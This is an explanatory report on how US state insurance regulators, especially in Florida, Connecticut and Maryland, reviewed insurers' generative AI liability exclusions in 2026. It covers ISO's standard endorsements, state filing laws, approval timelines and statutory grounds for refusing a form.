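# How Florida, Connecticut and other state insurance regulators reviewed AI exclusion filings in 2026

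## What is an AI exclusion, and why does a state review it?

On April 23, 2026, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that US state insurance regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business liability policies, citing an analysis by Wolfe Research, an investment research firm. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, and the applicants included Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to the summary in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

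An AI exclusion is a clause in an insurance policy that removes coverage for losses connected with artificial intelligence. Some insurers have written exclusions that apply to all AI, but the standard wordings, which many insurers share, apply only to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code. Most of the filings concern liability insurance, which pays when someone else brings a claim against the policyholder.

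### The policy that the exclusions change

The commercial general liability (CGL) policy is the standard liability policy for American businesses. It covers the ordinary ways a business can harm other people. Coverage A deals with bodily injury and property damage, such as when a customer slips on a wet floor or a plumber's bad joint floods a basement. Coverage B deals with "personal and advertising injury", a defined list of mostly non-physical harms such as libel, slander, false arrest and disparaging a competitor's goods. Coverage C pays small medical bills and matters little here. Under A and B, the insurer must pay damages and provide a legal defense, which can be worth more to a small firm than the damages.

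Each coverage starts with a broad promise, which a list of exclusions then narrows. An insurer that wants to change the standard text attaches an endorsement, a separate form that adds, deletes or rewrites a passage. A policy can have many endorsements. DAN Risk Retention Group's *Commercial General Liability Insurance* (2026) is about 60 pages long. The exclusions that apply to every customer begin on page 41 and include biological and chemical materials, sanctions, fireworks and nuclear incidents.

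Suppose a furniture company puts a chatbot on its website, and the chatbot tells a shopper that a rival's beds failed their fire tests. The statement is false and the rival sues. Under an ordinary CGL policy this is a Coverage B claim. The standard wording lists libel and disparagement, and it makes no distinction between a sentence that an employee wrote and one that a machine generated. The insurer would hire the lawyers and pay a settlement up to the policy limit, unless some other exclusion got in the way. (There are candidates. The standard form excludes statements that the policyholder knew to be false. It also excludes injury arising out of chatrooms and bulletin boards that the policyholder runs, and an insurer might try to stretch that one to a chatbot.)

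If the insurer adds an AI exclusion to the same policy, a single sentence withdraws Coverage B for any injury "arising out of" generative AI. The furniture company then pays for its own lawyers and settlement in the same suit, unless it holds another policy that covers the claim.

In a roughly similar case, Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google over false statements about it in AI-generated search results, and insurers cite recent lawsuits like that one as a reason for excluding the risk, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Google built the system it was sued over, but most CGL policyholders, like the furniture company, use a system that somebody else built.

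### Silent coverage

In the first version of the story, the furniture company has what insurers call silent coverage. The policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, so a claim that fits the general wording is covered whatever technology was involved. *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, a note for policyholders by the law firm Jones Day, gives other examples: an accident involving an autonomous vehicle fits naturally under a CGL or product liability policy, and a claim over a biased hiring tool may fall under employment practices cover.

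*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes general agreement that today's business policies cover AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed in Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), was more careful. She said traditional liability policies may cover the risk because they do not explicitly exclude it. Her version is safer, because a claim must still fit the policy even when no exclusion applies. If the chatbot had given a customer bad tax advice that cost him $20,000, a CGL policy would probably not have paid, because nobody was hurt or defamed and no property was damaged. An AI exclusion would therefore not have reduced the business's cover for that claim.

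When a claim does fit a policy's coverage terms, an insurer without an exclusion is in a weak position to deny it. Jones Day notes that courts have long read exclusions narrowly and in favor of coverage. Insurers learned the risk of having no exclusion when businesses hit by cyberattacks successfully argued that their traditional policies covered the losses because nothing in them excluded cyber events, as PYMNTS recounts. Insurers then wrote cyber exclusions and sold cyber insurance separately. Fenwick, another law firm, sees AI following a similar path.

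The insurers base their case for acting early on price. Joe Lam, a vice president at the data company Verisk who helped write the standard AI exclusions, told Jergler that an insurer takes on an exposure in exchange for a premium and has to be willing to accept the exposure at that premium. An insurer that set its premiums before chatbots were common has charged nothing for the risk of what a chatbot might say.

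Trade commentary is inconsistent about whether the exclusion reduces coverage or only clarifies what the policy always meant. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements Assault or Battery Generative AI Human Trafficking* (2025) says that the standard CGL forms never contemplated generative AI, and that the new endorsements "clarify this intent". A few lines later, it says that attaching one will generally reduce coverage, because nothing excluded the risk before. That reduction is what matters to a policyholder facing a lawsuit, and it is why regulators review the exclusion.

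### Why the reviewer is a state office

The United States has no federal insurance regulator with power over policy wording. In 1869 the Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Virginia* that issuing an insurance policy was not interstate commerce, which left insurance regulation to the states. The Court reversed course in 1944 in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association*, and federal antitrust law then applied to insurers, which were used to setting prices together. Congress responded with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which leaves the regulation and taxation of insurance to the states. Under the act, a federal statute overrides a state's insurance law only if the statute specifically relates to insurance, and federal antitrust law applies to the business of insurance only to the extent that the states do not regulate it.

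That last rule gave every state a reason to keep an active insurance department. It also bears directly on AI exclusions, because a shared drafting body writes the standard ones, and an agreement among competitors on what not to sell would ordinarily raise antitrust concerns. The rule's protection does not extend to boycotts, coercion or intimidation. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), nineteen states accused insurers of using such pressure to narrow the standard CGL forms, and the Supreme Court let part of the case go forward.

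An insurance department checks that insurers stay solvent and treat customers fairly. Solvency matters because a policyholder pays today for a promise that may fall due years later. The department also checks policies for misleading, unclear or unlawful terms, because few businesses can negotiate the text of a CGL policy and few owners read it. CSIS observes that regulators do not generally tell insurers which risks to take on, so an official reviewing an AI exclusion is not deciding whether anyone should insure chatbots. The department's two duties may also conflict, because an exclusion that protects the insurer's finances leaves the customer with less coverage.

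This review covers only part of the market. An admitted insurer holds a license in the state and follows its rules on policy forms; if it fails, a state guaranty fund pays many of its customers' claims, up to a cap. Surplus lines insurers hold no license in the state. They take business that admitted insurers turn down, usually through specially licensed brokers and generally without guaranty-fund protection. The state sets conditions for who may sell this cover and taxes the premium, but it generally does not review the wording. A surplus lines insurer can therefore add an AI exclusion without state approval, and counts of approvals will not include it. Some had already added such exclusions before the standard forms came out, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big “I”, the trade association of independent insurance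 agents.

### The three standard forms

Most insurers base their CGL policies on wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which Verisk owns. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, a law firm's alert for builders, says that ISO forms underpin about 82% of US property and casualty policies. A one-page ISO form can therefore matter more than a long one from a single insurer, though the 82% figure does not measure how many policies carry an AI exclusion.

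By Big “I”'s account insurers asked for a tool to deal with generative AI, and ISO's staff wrote three endorsements.

| Form | What it amends | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | CGL coverage part | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (Coverages A and B) |
| CG 40 48 | CGL coverage part | Personal and advertising injury only (Coverage B) |
| CG 35 08 | Products/completed operations coverage part | Bodily injury and property damage |

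The furniture company loses its defamation cover under either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48. If its chatbot instead told a customer to clean a mattress with bleach and ammonia, and the fumes put him in hospital, CG 40 47 would remove cover for his injury but CG 40 48 would not.

The third form, CG 35 08, amends only the separate products/completed operations part, which some businesses buy on its own (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025). A contractor with an ordinary CGL policy usually has its finished work covered under Coverage A, so the form to look for is CG 40 47. CG 35 08 is easy to misread, and Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* describes it as aimed at the cover that a contractor relies on after a job closes.

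All three forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that has learned from data and can "create content or responses", such as text, code, pictures, sound or video. Verisk told Big “I” that it based the definition on existing ones from government and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate.

Read literally, the definition leaves out many AI systems, such as those that sort parcels or flag suspicious payments, because they create no content. But "responses" is vague, and an insurer could argue that a credit score is a response to an application. Cohen Seglias thinks the exclusion may be broad enough to bar claims involving any aspect of AI. That reading seems to go further than the text, since the word "generative" would add little if the exclusion covered all AI.

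The breadth comes more from the phrase "arising out of" and from what the sentence omits. ISO's new assault-or-battery exclusion, part of the same batch, specifies whose conduct counts and lists the kinds of negligence it applies to, from hiring to supervision. The AI exclusion does not specify who must have used the system, how large a part it must have played, or whether it matters that a person checked the output. *What construction companies should know*, an alert from the insurance broker Gallagher, gives the hypothetical example of a shop drawing, made with AI help, whose error contributes to a structural failure. Even though staff reviewed and approved the drawing, the insurer may still argue that the loss arose out of generative AI. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage told Insurance Business that a contractor who used AI for a single estimate could find a later claim excluded if that estimate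 contributed to it. These are readings by brokers and researchers, who have reason to warn their customers, and courts have not yet settled how broadly the wording applies.

All three ISO forms are optional, so each insurer decides whether to adopt one and which customers get it. In Jergler's article, Lam argues for the forms by saying that an underwriter who cannot exclude a risk might refuse to insure the customer at all. McMullin expects competition to discourage some insurers from adopting sweeping AI exclusions, since they make a policy harder to sell to companies that use AI all day.

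Accounts differ on how many forms there are. PYMNTS counts two, which matches the pair that amends the CGL coverage part. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, adds CG 35 08 to make three, as do most lawyers who write about the forms. Other accounts give six, which most likely includes versions for other kinds of policy. Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) says that several lines of business filed endorsements on generative AI and related subjects that year. The extra forms are most likely for umbrella insurance, which pays once a claim has used up the limit of the policy beneath it, since ISO filed new umbrella endorsements within days of the CGL ones. Verisk's review does not list the individual forms, so this explanation of the six is an inference. The versions for small-business package policies and for farms do not belong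 in the count, because Verisk still listed them as planned for 2026.

About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that insurers filed in the first months of 2026 were for umbrella and excess policies, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), which reports a webinar by the filing-data firm Insuraviews. A business can therefore keep AI cover in its CGL policy but lose it in the umbrella or excess policy that covers its largest claims.

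### From filing to first use

ISO announced its CGL filing to insurers on July 17, 2025. In the notice, listed in PropertyCasualty360's *Circular Tracker 7/17/2025* (2025), ISO proposed an effective date of January 1, 2026 and said it was not yet putting the forms into use anywhere. The umbrella filing followed on July 28 with the same proposed date. On August 5 ISO sent out final copies of the CGL endorsements under the filing number GL-2025-OFR25, with a sample notice that insurers could adapt for their policyholders, as PropertyCasualty360's *Circular Tracker 8/5/2025* (2025) records. ISO packaged the AI forms with exclusions for assault, human trafficking and punitive damages and a revised war exclusion. Such work is routine for ISO, whose filings for 2025 Verisk puts at about 2,000.

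That autumn, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. According to The Decoder, AIG told the Illinois insurance department that generative AI is a far-reaching technology and that claims over it are likely to increase. Berkley's proposed exclusion was much broader than ISO's and would have applied to any use of AI.

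The first exclusions took effect in January 2026, and Gallagher reports that CG 40 47 has begun to appear on CGL policies. Lam, who helped write the form, said in July 2026 that he did not yet know how many insurers were adopting it.

Some jurisdictions had still not approved the package containing the standard AI exclusions three months after its proposed start date of January 1, and about two weeks before The Information's report. On April 6, 2026, ISO told insurers that it was revising another endorsement from the package and would withdraw the earlier edition wherever regulators had "not yet approved filing GL-2025-OFR25". The notice, published by PropertyCasualty360 (2026), does not name those jurisdictions.

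## How does a filed exclusion become usable?

ISO proposed a single start date for its AI exclusions, January 1, 2026, but could not impose it because each state decides when an admitted insurer may attach a new form to a policy. The steps are much the same everywhere. States differ mainly in which steps must be complete before an insurer can use the form.

### From submission to effective date

According to the NAIC's *Product Filing Review Handbook* (2024), the insurer first drafts the wording, prices it, and writes underwriting rules that tell its staff which customers to accept and on what terms. It then submits the form through SERFF, or through I-File in Florida. More than 7,000 insurers, drafting bodies and filing agents use SERFF, which handles over half a million transactions a year. The state insurance departments that use SERFF share the software but make their own decisions, so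 an insurer that wants an exclusion in forty states may need forty separate decisions.

The filing contains the form, a standard cover document and usually a memorandum explaining the insurer's reasons. An insurer might write, for example, that claims over generative AI are likely to increase, as AIG told the Illinois department.

Intake staff first check that the filing is complete. They may reject it for reasons unrelated to its content. For example, the Texas Department of Insurance lists two wildfire-risk models as "rejected due to incorrect name" in June 2025, and the department cleared both in July under new file numbers. A complete filing goes to one or more reviewers, who check whether the form includes what state law requires, leaves out what it prohibits, and meets any readability rules.

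A reviewer who finds a problem sends an objection letter. The Washington Administrative Code's *Rules for responding to an objection letter*, for example, which is not specific to commercial liability, requires the letter to give the reasons for disapproval and cite the relevant law. The insurer must answer each objection separately and, where its form does not comply, describe the change and attach a replacement. If a reviewer objects that an exclusion never defines "artificial intelligence", and the state approves a replacement that uses ISO's definition of generative AI, the approved exclusion is narrower than the one the insurer first proposed, and perhaps narrower than the one it uses in a neighboring state.

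Many objections are more mundane than that. Alvarado, Quiñonez and Brown (2024), in *Analyzing insurance product filings with artificial intelligence and large language models*, used a language model to sort the objections in more than 5,000 home insurance filings from California, New York and Texas. New York's reviewers wanted new wording marked up against the old. Texas's reviewers wanted the state's own file numbers whenever an insurer adopted somebody else's filing. California's reviewers warned that they would disapprove and close a filing if the insurer missed the reply deadline. The frequency of each objection is probably a poor guide to commercial insurance, because states tend to put more effort into reviewing household policies, but the procedures are likely to be similar.

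Alvarado and colleagues also describe "desk rules", a department's usually unpublished interpretations of its own regulations. Insurers learn these rules only through experience, and they had little of it when they began filing AI exclusions.

The review ends when the department approves the form, accepts it for filing or disapproves it, or when the insurer withdraws it. After a disapproval, the insurer has to start over and pay the filing fees again.

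The effective date is a separate matter, and one filing may have two. For example, a home insurer in a Mississippi Insurance Department (2024) bulletin set February 12, 2025 for new policies and February 22 for renewals. The rule for which policies a date covers can also vary by state. For a different revision of its liability forms, ISO used policies "written on or after" April 1, 2027 in most states, but policies "effective on or after" that date in Florida, Louisiana, Maryland, North Carolina and Puerto Rico (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). If an insurer writes a policy in March 2027 to begin on April 15, the new forms apply in Maryland but, on a plain reading, not in Ohio.

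### Filing through ISO or alone

An insurer can write its own exclusion, as W. R. Berkley did, and take it through all these steps itself. In most states, insurers can instead authorize ISO to file for them, and many of them don't need to file anything more once a state has cleared an ISO form. An insurer that wants a different result has to file for one of the three options in NAIC's handbook, which are to implement ISO's material at another time, implement it with modifications, or not implement it. An insurer that ignores ISO's notices can therefore end up with permission to use CG 40 47 without having decided whether to use it.

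A filing to delay adoption is short. In the same Mississippi bulletin, American Zurich and six sister companies delayed adopting ISO's latest rule and loss costs (ISO's estimates of the part of the price that pays for claims) for general liability. That filing had nothing to do with AI, but an insurer can delay an AI exclusion in the same way. This would create a public record that cites the exclusion even though the insurer is not using it, at least for now. A count of filings by form number alone would include that record.

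ISO's timetable has several stages, and its notices are easy to misread. PropertyCasualty360 reports that when ISO sent out final copies of the AI endorsements in August 2025, it warned that it was not announcing their implementation in any jurisdiction. ISO does not file its sample policyholder notices with regulators, so regulators may not have reviewed the explanation that a business owner is most likely to read.

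The later stages can go quickly. ISO submitted another CGL revision on June 1, 2026 (PropertyCasualty360, 2026). Six weeks later, it announced that it was implementing the revision in 48 jurisdictions for policies written from October 1 (PropertyCasualty360, 2026). The 48 were Guam, Puerto Rico and every state except California, Hawaii, New York and West Virginia. The package with the AI exclusions, by contrast, was still pending in some jurisdictions after almost nine months.

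A single drafting decision can produce many records. ISO filed the CGL endorsements separately from the rules for using them, and did the same for umbrella policies, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). Four filings in some fifty jurisdictions come to about 200 records, before counting any filings by insurers. In Texas in 2025, AAIS, another organization that drafts standard forms, proposed a rule supplement on PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals". It filed the supplement separately for ten insurance programs and refiled one of them, which made eleven entries, and then withdrew them all.

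Other decisions leave almost no record. An insurer that relies on ISO's filing and attaches CG 40 47 unchanged may have no record of its own. In December 2025, City National introduced a program for small businesses in Mississippi and adopted, in one sentence, all the ISO general liability forms approved for use there, according to the Mississippi Insurance Department (2025). If those forms included the AI exclusions, City National gained the right to use them through an entry that doesn't mention AI. ISO's own entries can also be uninformative. Texas describes the rule accompanying the new endorsements only as one "to accommodate new multistate endorsements". Insurance Business points out that surplus lines insurers also leave no record.

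Anyone can look up the records. Big I New York's *How to Search for Insurance Carrier Filings Using SERFF* shows insurance agents how to use the search page, which covers one state at a time. Counting filings nationally requires repeating the search in every state and then deciding which entries are duplicates, delays or withdrawals.

### When the insurer may start

The type of filing law determines how long the insurer waits to use a filed exclusion. The examples below come from the commercial insurance entries in NAIC's *Form Filing Methods for Property/Casualty* (2024), which charts each state's rule.

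| Type of law | What must happen before use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The state approves the form, or a deadline passes | New York: 30 days |
| File and use | The insurer files and, in some states, waits | Colorado: compliance certificate 31 days ahead |
| Use and file | Nothing; the insurer files afterwards | Tennessee: within 15 days of the effective date |
| Informational filing | Nothing; the insurer files for the record | Missouri: within 10 days of use |
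| Exemption | Nothing; the insurer need not file | South Dakota: all commercial forms |

An informational filing can also be a use-and-file filing, as under Missouri's rule, because "informational" describes what the filing is for and "use and file" describes when it is due.

In the chart, 31 states have prior approval for commercial forms, ten have file and use, and four have use and file. Alaska and Florida let the insurer choose between prior approval and file and use. Massachusetts and South Dakota exempt business insurance from filing, and Hawaii has no provision. These counts are approximate because the chart dates from June 2024 and reduces each statute to a line or two. Texas, for example, counts as a prior approval state but exempts "certain commercial lines" that the chart does not name.

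Prior approval is often the slow route, but not always. Georgia's commissioner has 90 days to review a form and can take another 90. Mississippi's insurers file at least 14 days before a monthly meeting. But many prior approval states have a deemer provision, under which a form counts as approved if the department does not act by a deadline. New York's deadline is 30 days, so an insurer there may be able to start using a form a day earlier than in Colorado, which does not require approval. South Carolina has file and use with a 60-day wait that the director can double. Trade articles also blur the categories. Big “I” describes file and use as automatic approval when a state fails to reject a form in time, but that describes a deemer provision. Under file and use as NAIC defines it, the form needs no approval, though the department can still disapprove it later.

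Deemer deadlines are also less firm than they look, because regulators can ask insurers to waive them. In California, Alvarado and colleagues found that this request was the most common type of objection, because virtually all home insurance filings there took longer than the 60 days allowed. An insurer can refuse, but the official making the request is also about to rule on its filing.

Washington State combines use and file with a review by the commissioner. A business insurer has 30 days after issuing a policy to file the form, and the commissioner then has 30 days to rule on it, with a possible 15-day extension. A policy could therefore carry an AI exclusion for up to 75 days before the state decides whether the exclusion is acceptable. It is less clear how a refusal would affect policies already sold. NAIC's handbook notes that a state's disapproval of a price already in use usually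 applies only to the future, but it gives no matching rule for wording.

Insurers often don't have to file the forms they use for large buyers. Virginia exempts "large commercial risks" from filing, so a form used only for them leaves no record. Pennsylvania exempts such customers only from prior approval. Colorado, Kansas, Michigan and several other states have similar rules, though they use different names for the customers who qualify. The usual argument is that a big company has brokers and lawyers to read its policies. An insurer could therefore add an AI exclusion to the policies of a state's largest businesses without any official having seen it, but have to wait for review before offering the same wording to a small business.

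Some state legislators want to go much further. In July, the National Council of Insurance Legislators re-adopted a model law that would create a "no-file system for commercial lines" (NCOIL, 2026). The model law is only a proposal for states with stricter rules, and it deals mainly with prices.

### One exclusion in three states

Suppose an insurer writes its own generative AI exclusion and files it in New York, Colorado and Indiana on Monday, March 2, 2026, for ordinary business customers who don't qualify for any exemption.

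In New York, the insurer may use the form as soon as the superintendent approves it, or after 30 days, around April 1, if the superintendent does nothing. The chart lists no extension for New York, so a reviewer who still has doubts on day 29 would presumably have to disapprove the form or persuade the insurer to wait. The public record should end in an approval, but it may not show whether anyone examined the wording, although a gap of exactly 30 days would hint that no one did.

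In Colorado, the insurer files a certificate stating that the form complies with state law, and it can use the form no earlier than April 2. If the department does nothing before then, the record shows that the insurer certified its own form and that nobody stopped the insurer from using it.

Indiana requires the filing within 30 days *after* use begins, so the insurer could have been attaching the exclusion to policies since January 31. The March 2 filing is for information only. Its disposition is likely to be a word such as "filed" or "accepted", which does not indicate the regulator's opinion of the exclusion.

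In early April, the insurer could be using identical wording in all three states even though no official had made a decision in any of them. Or it might have gone through two rounds of objections in New York and be using different wording there. A table that marked all three states "approved" would not distinguish between these cases.

### What "approved" can mean

An approval may mean that a reviewer examined and accepted the form, that nobody objected before a deadline, or only that the department recorded it. Even an express approval does not guarantee a close reading, since some filings "might simply be approved when received", according to NAIC's handbook.

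Official and industry records often merge these outcomes. In a notice listed by PropertyCasualty360 (2025), ISO refers insurers to a list of jurisdictions that have "approved or acknowledged" its filings. The Texas Department of Insurance uses a single column headed "date approved/accepted". For the rule that accompanies ISO's AI exclusions, that column shows October 30, 2025, fifteen weeks after ISO announced the filing. All eleven of the withdrawn PFAS filings also have dates there, so a program that treated every date as an approval would wrongly count them as approved.

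ISO's implementation notices are no better evidence of approval. The 48 jurisdictions in its July 2026 notice included Massachusetts and South Dakota, where, according to the NAIC, insurers don't need to file commercial forms. In its notice for the 2027 revision, ISO reported that Florida's regulator considered one of the forms, on drones, exempt from filing and usable without approval.

The Information's figure of more than 80% is hard to interpret without knowing which outcomes count as approvals. In at least the three states with the most approvals, the law gives officials time to review a form before insurers use it. Connecticut requires prior approval, with a 30-day review period. Florida requires insurers to file 30 days ahead under either of its filing methods, and Maryland has a waiting period of 30 working days.

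## What can Florida, Connecticut and Maryland check?

Officials in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, the states that reportedly approved the most AI exclusions, can refuse a commercial liability form that breaks insurance law. Florida's officials can also refuse one that is ambiguous or misleading. But the filing and disapproval provisions in these states do not give officials a general power to refuse a commercial liability exclusion simply because it leaves businesses without coverage. Florida's and Maryland's health insurance rules come closer to giving them that power.

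### Two routes through Florida

An insurer with a new commercial liability form can either ask Florida for approval or certify the form itself. Either way, it must file at least 30 days before using the form.

Section 627.410 of the Florida Statutes, in the Florida Senate's *Filing, approval of forms* (2025), governs the approval route. The Office of Insurance Regulation, the state's insurance department, has 30 days to approve or disapprove the form, plus another 15 if it notifies the insurer before the 30 days end. If the office doesn't decide in time, the form counts as approved. The office may later withdraw an approval "for cause", and the insurer must then stop using the form.

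In Florida, an insurer can use an AI exclusion in a CGL policy without state approval if it certifies the form. Section 627.4102, in the Florida Senate's *Informational filing of forms* (2025), exempts certified property and casualty forms from approval, except those for workers' compensation and personal insurance. The insurer submits the form electronically with a notarized certificate. The statute sets the certificate's exact wording. The signer declares that company staff have "thoroughly and diligently reviewed" the filing and that every form in it complies with Florida law. The signer can be the president, chief executive, general counsel or the employee responsible for the filing.

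The office can still read a certified form, but section 627.4102 does not require it to look for violations. If it finds one, it may move the filing to the approval route, and a new review period starts on the day it notifies the insurer.

In an undated notice, *Updated Resources for Commercial and Personal Policy Forms*, the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation recommends the certified route to insurers as a way to "get their products to market quickly" and supplies checklists of the relevant law. An insurer that has already asked for approval can convert its filing to a certified one, but the office recommends letting it finish its review if it has begun corresponding about the filing. Since the office offers this conversion, some insurers evidently do ask for approval of commercial forms.

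A table may list an AI exclusion as approved in Florida when the insurer only certified the form and the state accepted the filing without approving it. Florida's high rank in a count of approvals is therefore weak evidence that its officials examined many exclusions.

Florida's office may see the notice that explains an exclusion to customers, while other regulators may never see it. When a change at renewal requires a Notice of Change in Policy Terms, a Florida insurer using the certified route must include that notice form in its filing. An official who opens the filing can compare the exclusion with the explanation customers will get.

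### Florida's grounds for refusal

Section 627.411 lists the reasons for which the office can disapprove a form or withdraw an approval. According to the text in Syfert's *Florida Statute 627.411* (2025), a Florida lawyer's annotated copy, the office must disapprove a form "only if" at least one of them applies. Most of the list could in principle apply to a commercial liability form:

- The form violates the insurance code.
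- It contains inconsistent, ambiguous or misleading clauses, or exceptions that "deceptively affect the risk purported to be assumed" in the general coverage.
- It has a misleading title or heading.
- Its print makes an important provision substantially illegible.
- It excludes HIV or AIDS, or limits coverage for them more than for other illnesses.

The remaining grounds deal with fairness and don't apply to business liability forms. The office can refuse a residential property form whose provisions are "unfair or inequitable". It can refuse a health insurance form for the same reason, or if the benefits are unreasonable for the premium or a provision is contrary to public policy. An official who thinks an AI exclusion is unfair to a small furniture company has no equivalent ground for refusing it.

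Ambiguity is a more promising ground for objection. An official could object to the vague word "responses" in ISO's definition of generative AI, or to the open-ended phrase "arising out of". W. R. Berkley's much broader exclusion might be easier to defend on this ground than a narrower form with a vague definition, because an exclusion can be broad without being ambiguous.

The word "deceptively" also limits the office. Suppose an insurer sells liability coverage to a company whose only business is a chatbot, and attaches an exclusion that removes nearly every claim the company is likely to face. One could argue that the exclusion is deceptive because the policy still appears to provide the coverage it removes. But the insurer would reply that a form headed "exclusion" and naming generative AI deceives nobody. The exclusion's effect is also hard to judge, because the office reviews the form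 before the insurer attaches it to any policy, and the same form may make little difference to a bakery. The office could much more easily refuse a form that removed AI claims under the title "technology clarification".

Unlike the other grounds, the HIV ground forbids an exclusion because of its subject, however clearly the insurer writes it. Florida's legislature could add a similar ground for AI, but the 2025 list has none. The legislature last amended the section in 2016, years before generative AI became a common business tool.

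### Connecticut

Section 38a-676(c) of Connecticut's General Statutes requires an insurer to file a commercial policy form or endorsement before issuing it. The commissioner must disapprove a form if "at any time" he finds that it violates the state's insurance rating laws or "any other provision of law". He must state his reasons, and the insurer can seek review of the order. The Connecticut General Assembly's 2026 supplement to the chapter, *Personal and Commercial Risk Insurance Rating Practices*, changes only a section on personal insurance rates, so this rule remained in force.

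The subsection gives no number of days for commercial liability forms. NAIC's chart, which also cites the department's regulations, classifies Connecticut as a prior approval state with a 30-day wait that the commissioner can extend by another 30. In a 2016 bulletin, however, the Connecticut Insurance Department called Connecticut a "File and Use" state and told insurers that the 30 days run from the submission date in SERFF. An insurer can start using the form on about the same day under either label, but the label affects any count of approvals because a file-and-use form needs no approval.

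The department must tell an insurer within 15 days whether a filing is complete, and it generally reviews forms in the order they arrive, according to Justia's *Policy form acceptance* (2024). The 2016 bulletin requires a statement of the filing's purpose, a completed checklist and a side-by-side comparison for any revised form.

Some commercial insurance may skip this review. In February 2008, Connecticut's insurance department had a backlog of about 2,500 filings and began a one-year pilot that exempted certain complicated policies from initial review (Insurance Journal's *Conn. Exempts Some Insurers’ Form and Rate Filings* (2008)). The department reasoned that these policies have few buyers, who typically consult a lawyer. The exemption covered commercial excess and umbrella insurance (Insurance Journal (2008)), which account for a large share of the AI exclusion filings. If Connecticut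 still exempts these policies, its officials may have recorded many AI exclusions without first reviewing them.

In July 2024 the Connecticut department narrowed the exemption by removing claims-made policies, which cover claims made during the policy period and had been exempt since 2012. Commissioner Andrew Mais made the change after a sample of the forms turned up "various compliance issues", according to Insurance Journal's *Claims Made Commercial Lines Filings Now Subject to Scrutiny in Connecticut* (2024). An AI exclusion for a claims-made professional liability policy therefore now gets a full review. The change did not affect occurrence policies, which cover injuries that happen during the policy period. Many CGL policies are occurrence policies, and their exclusions get a full review unless general liability is on the bulletin's list of exempt lines.

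In Connecticut, an insurer must still file a form that is exempt from review, and one of its officers must certify that the form complies with state law and that the Connecticut Insurance Department has not disapproved it before. (Florida accepts the signature of a less senior employee.) An earlier exemption bulletin from the department describes an audit in which staff select some exempt filings for complete review. If a form fails, the insurer has to correct it and reissue the contracts that broke the law. A business could therefore buy a policy with an unlawful exclusion and receive a corrected one later.

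Some insurers in the 2024 review had left out language that Connecticut's regulations require, including terms that let a customer report a claim after the policy ends. The department can insist on those terms, which affect how much coverage a customer has, because a regulation requires them. Section 38a-676(c) contains no similar requirement to cover AI claims and no general test of whether a commercial policy covers enough. Unlike Florida's law, it also doesn't list ambiguity or misleading wording as separate grounds, although an official could use "any other provision of law" to apply another statute that forbids them.

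Connecticut's law also addresses the antitrust problem of shared forms. Insurers may prepare policy wording together and use the forms of an organization such as ISO, but they may not agree with one another to stick to those forms. Use of the same form by several insurers is not enough to prove an agreement, so if every admitted insurer in Connecticut attached CG 40 47, a regulator would need further evidence that they had agreed to do so.

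An insurer that fails to file may still be able to rely on its exclusion. The legislature's annotations to section 38a-676 cite a case in which the court held that an insurer's failure to file an endorsement excluding horses did not invalidate the endorsement. The same reasoning might help an insurer that forgot to file an AI exclusion, although a court could treat an exclusion differently if the commissioner had disapproved it.

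### Maryland

In Maryland, commercial liability forms fall under title 11, subtitle 2 of the Insurance Article, which applies to casualty insurance (Justia's *Scope of subtitle* (2013)). Title 12, subtitle 2 also has a section on the approval of forms, but it covers life insurance, health insurance and annuities.

Section 11-206, as published by the Maryland General Assembly, requires the insurer to file the form and wait 30 working days. The commissioner can extend the wait by up to 30 more working days, or end it early for a form he has reviewed. NAIC's chart classifies Maryland as file and use, but the section is a deemer provision, meaning that a filing counts as approved unless the commissioner disapproves it in time. NAIC calls Connecticut a prior approval state, but Connecticut's own department calls it file and use.

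Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an insurer files its own AI exclusion on March 2, 2026. The approximate dates are:

| Filing | Earliest use if officials do nothing | Earliest use after the longest extension |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, approval route | April 1 | April 16 |
| Florida, certified | April 1 | No extension, but the office can move a noncompliant form to the approval route |
| Connecticut, reviewed line | April 1 | May 1 |
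| Maryland | April 13 | May 26 |

Maryland's dates can be delayed further if an insurer leaves out supporting information that the commissioner needs to judge the filing. The waiting period then begins only when the insurer supplies that information. If that happens on April 1, the earliest date moves to about May 13. The public can read the filing and its supporting material from the day the insurer files them, so a broker could read the insurer's case for an AI exclusion before any ruling.

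The Maryland Insurance Administration's *General Filing Requirements for Property and Casualty Insurers*, revised in January 2026, requires an insurer that changes an existing form to state whether the change broadens or narrows coverage. An insurer that files a new form must explain the form's purpose. An AI exclusion is usually a new endorsement, so an insurer that reads the instructions literally could explain the exclusion's purpose without stating that it narrows coverage. A reviewer might still object to that omission, because section 11-206 separately requires every filing to indicate the "character and extent of the coverage". The fee is $125 per form, up to $1,000 per filing, and affiliated insurers that submit identical forms pay only once. These fees are unlikely to deter an insurer from filing an AI exclusion.

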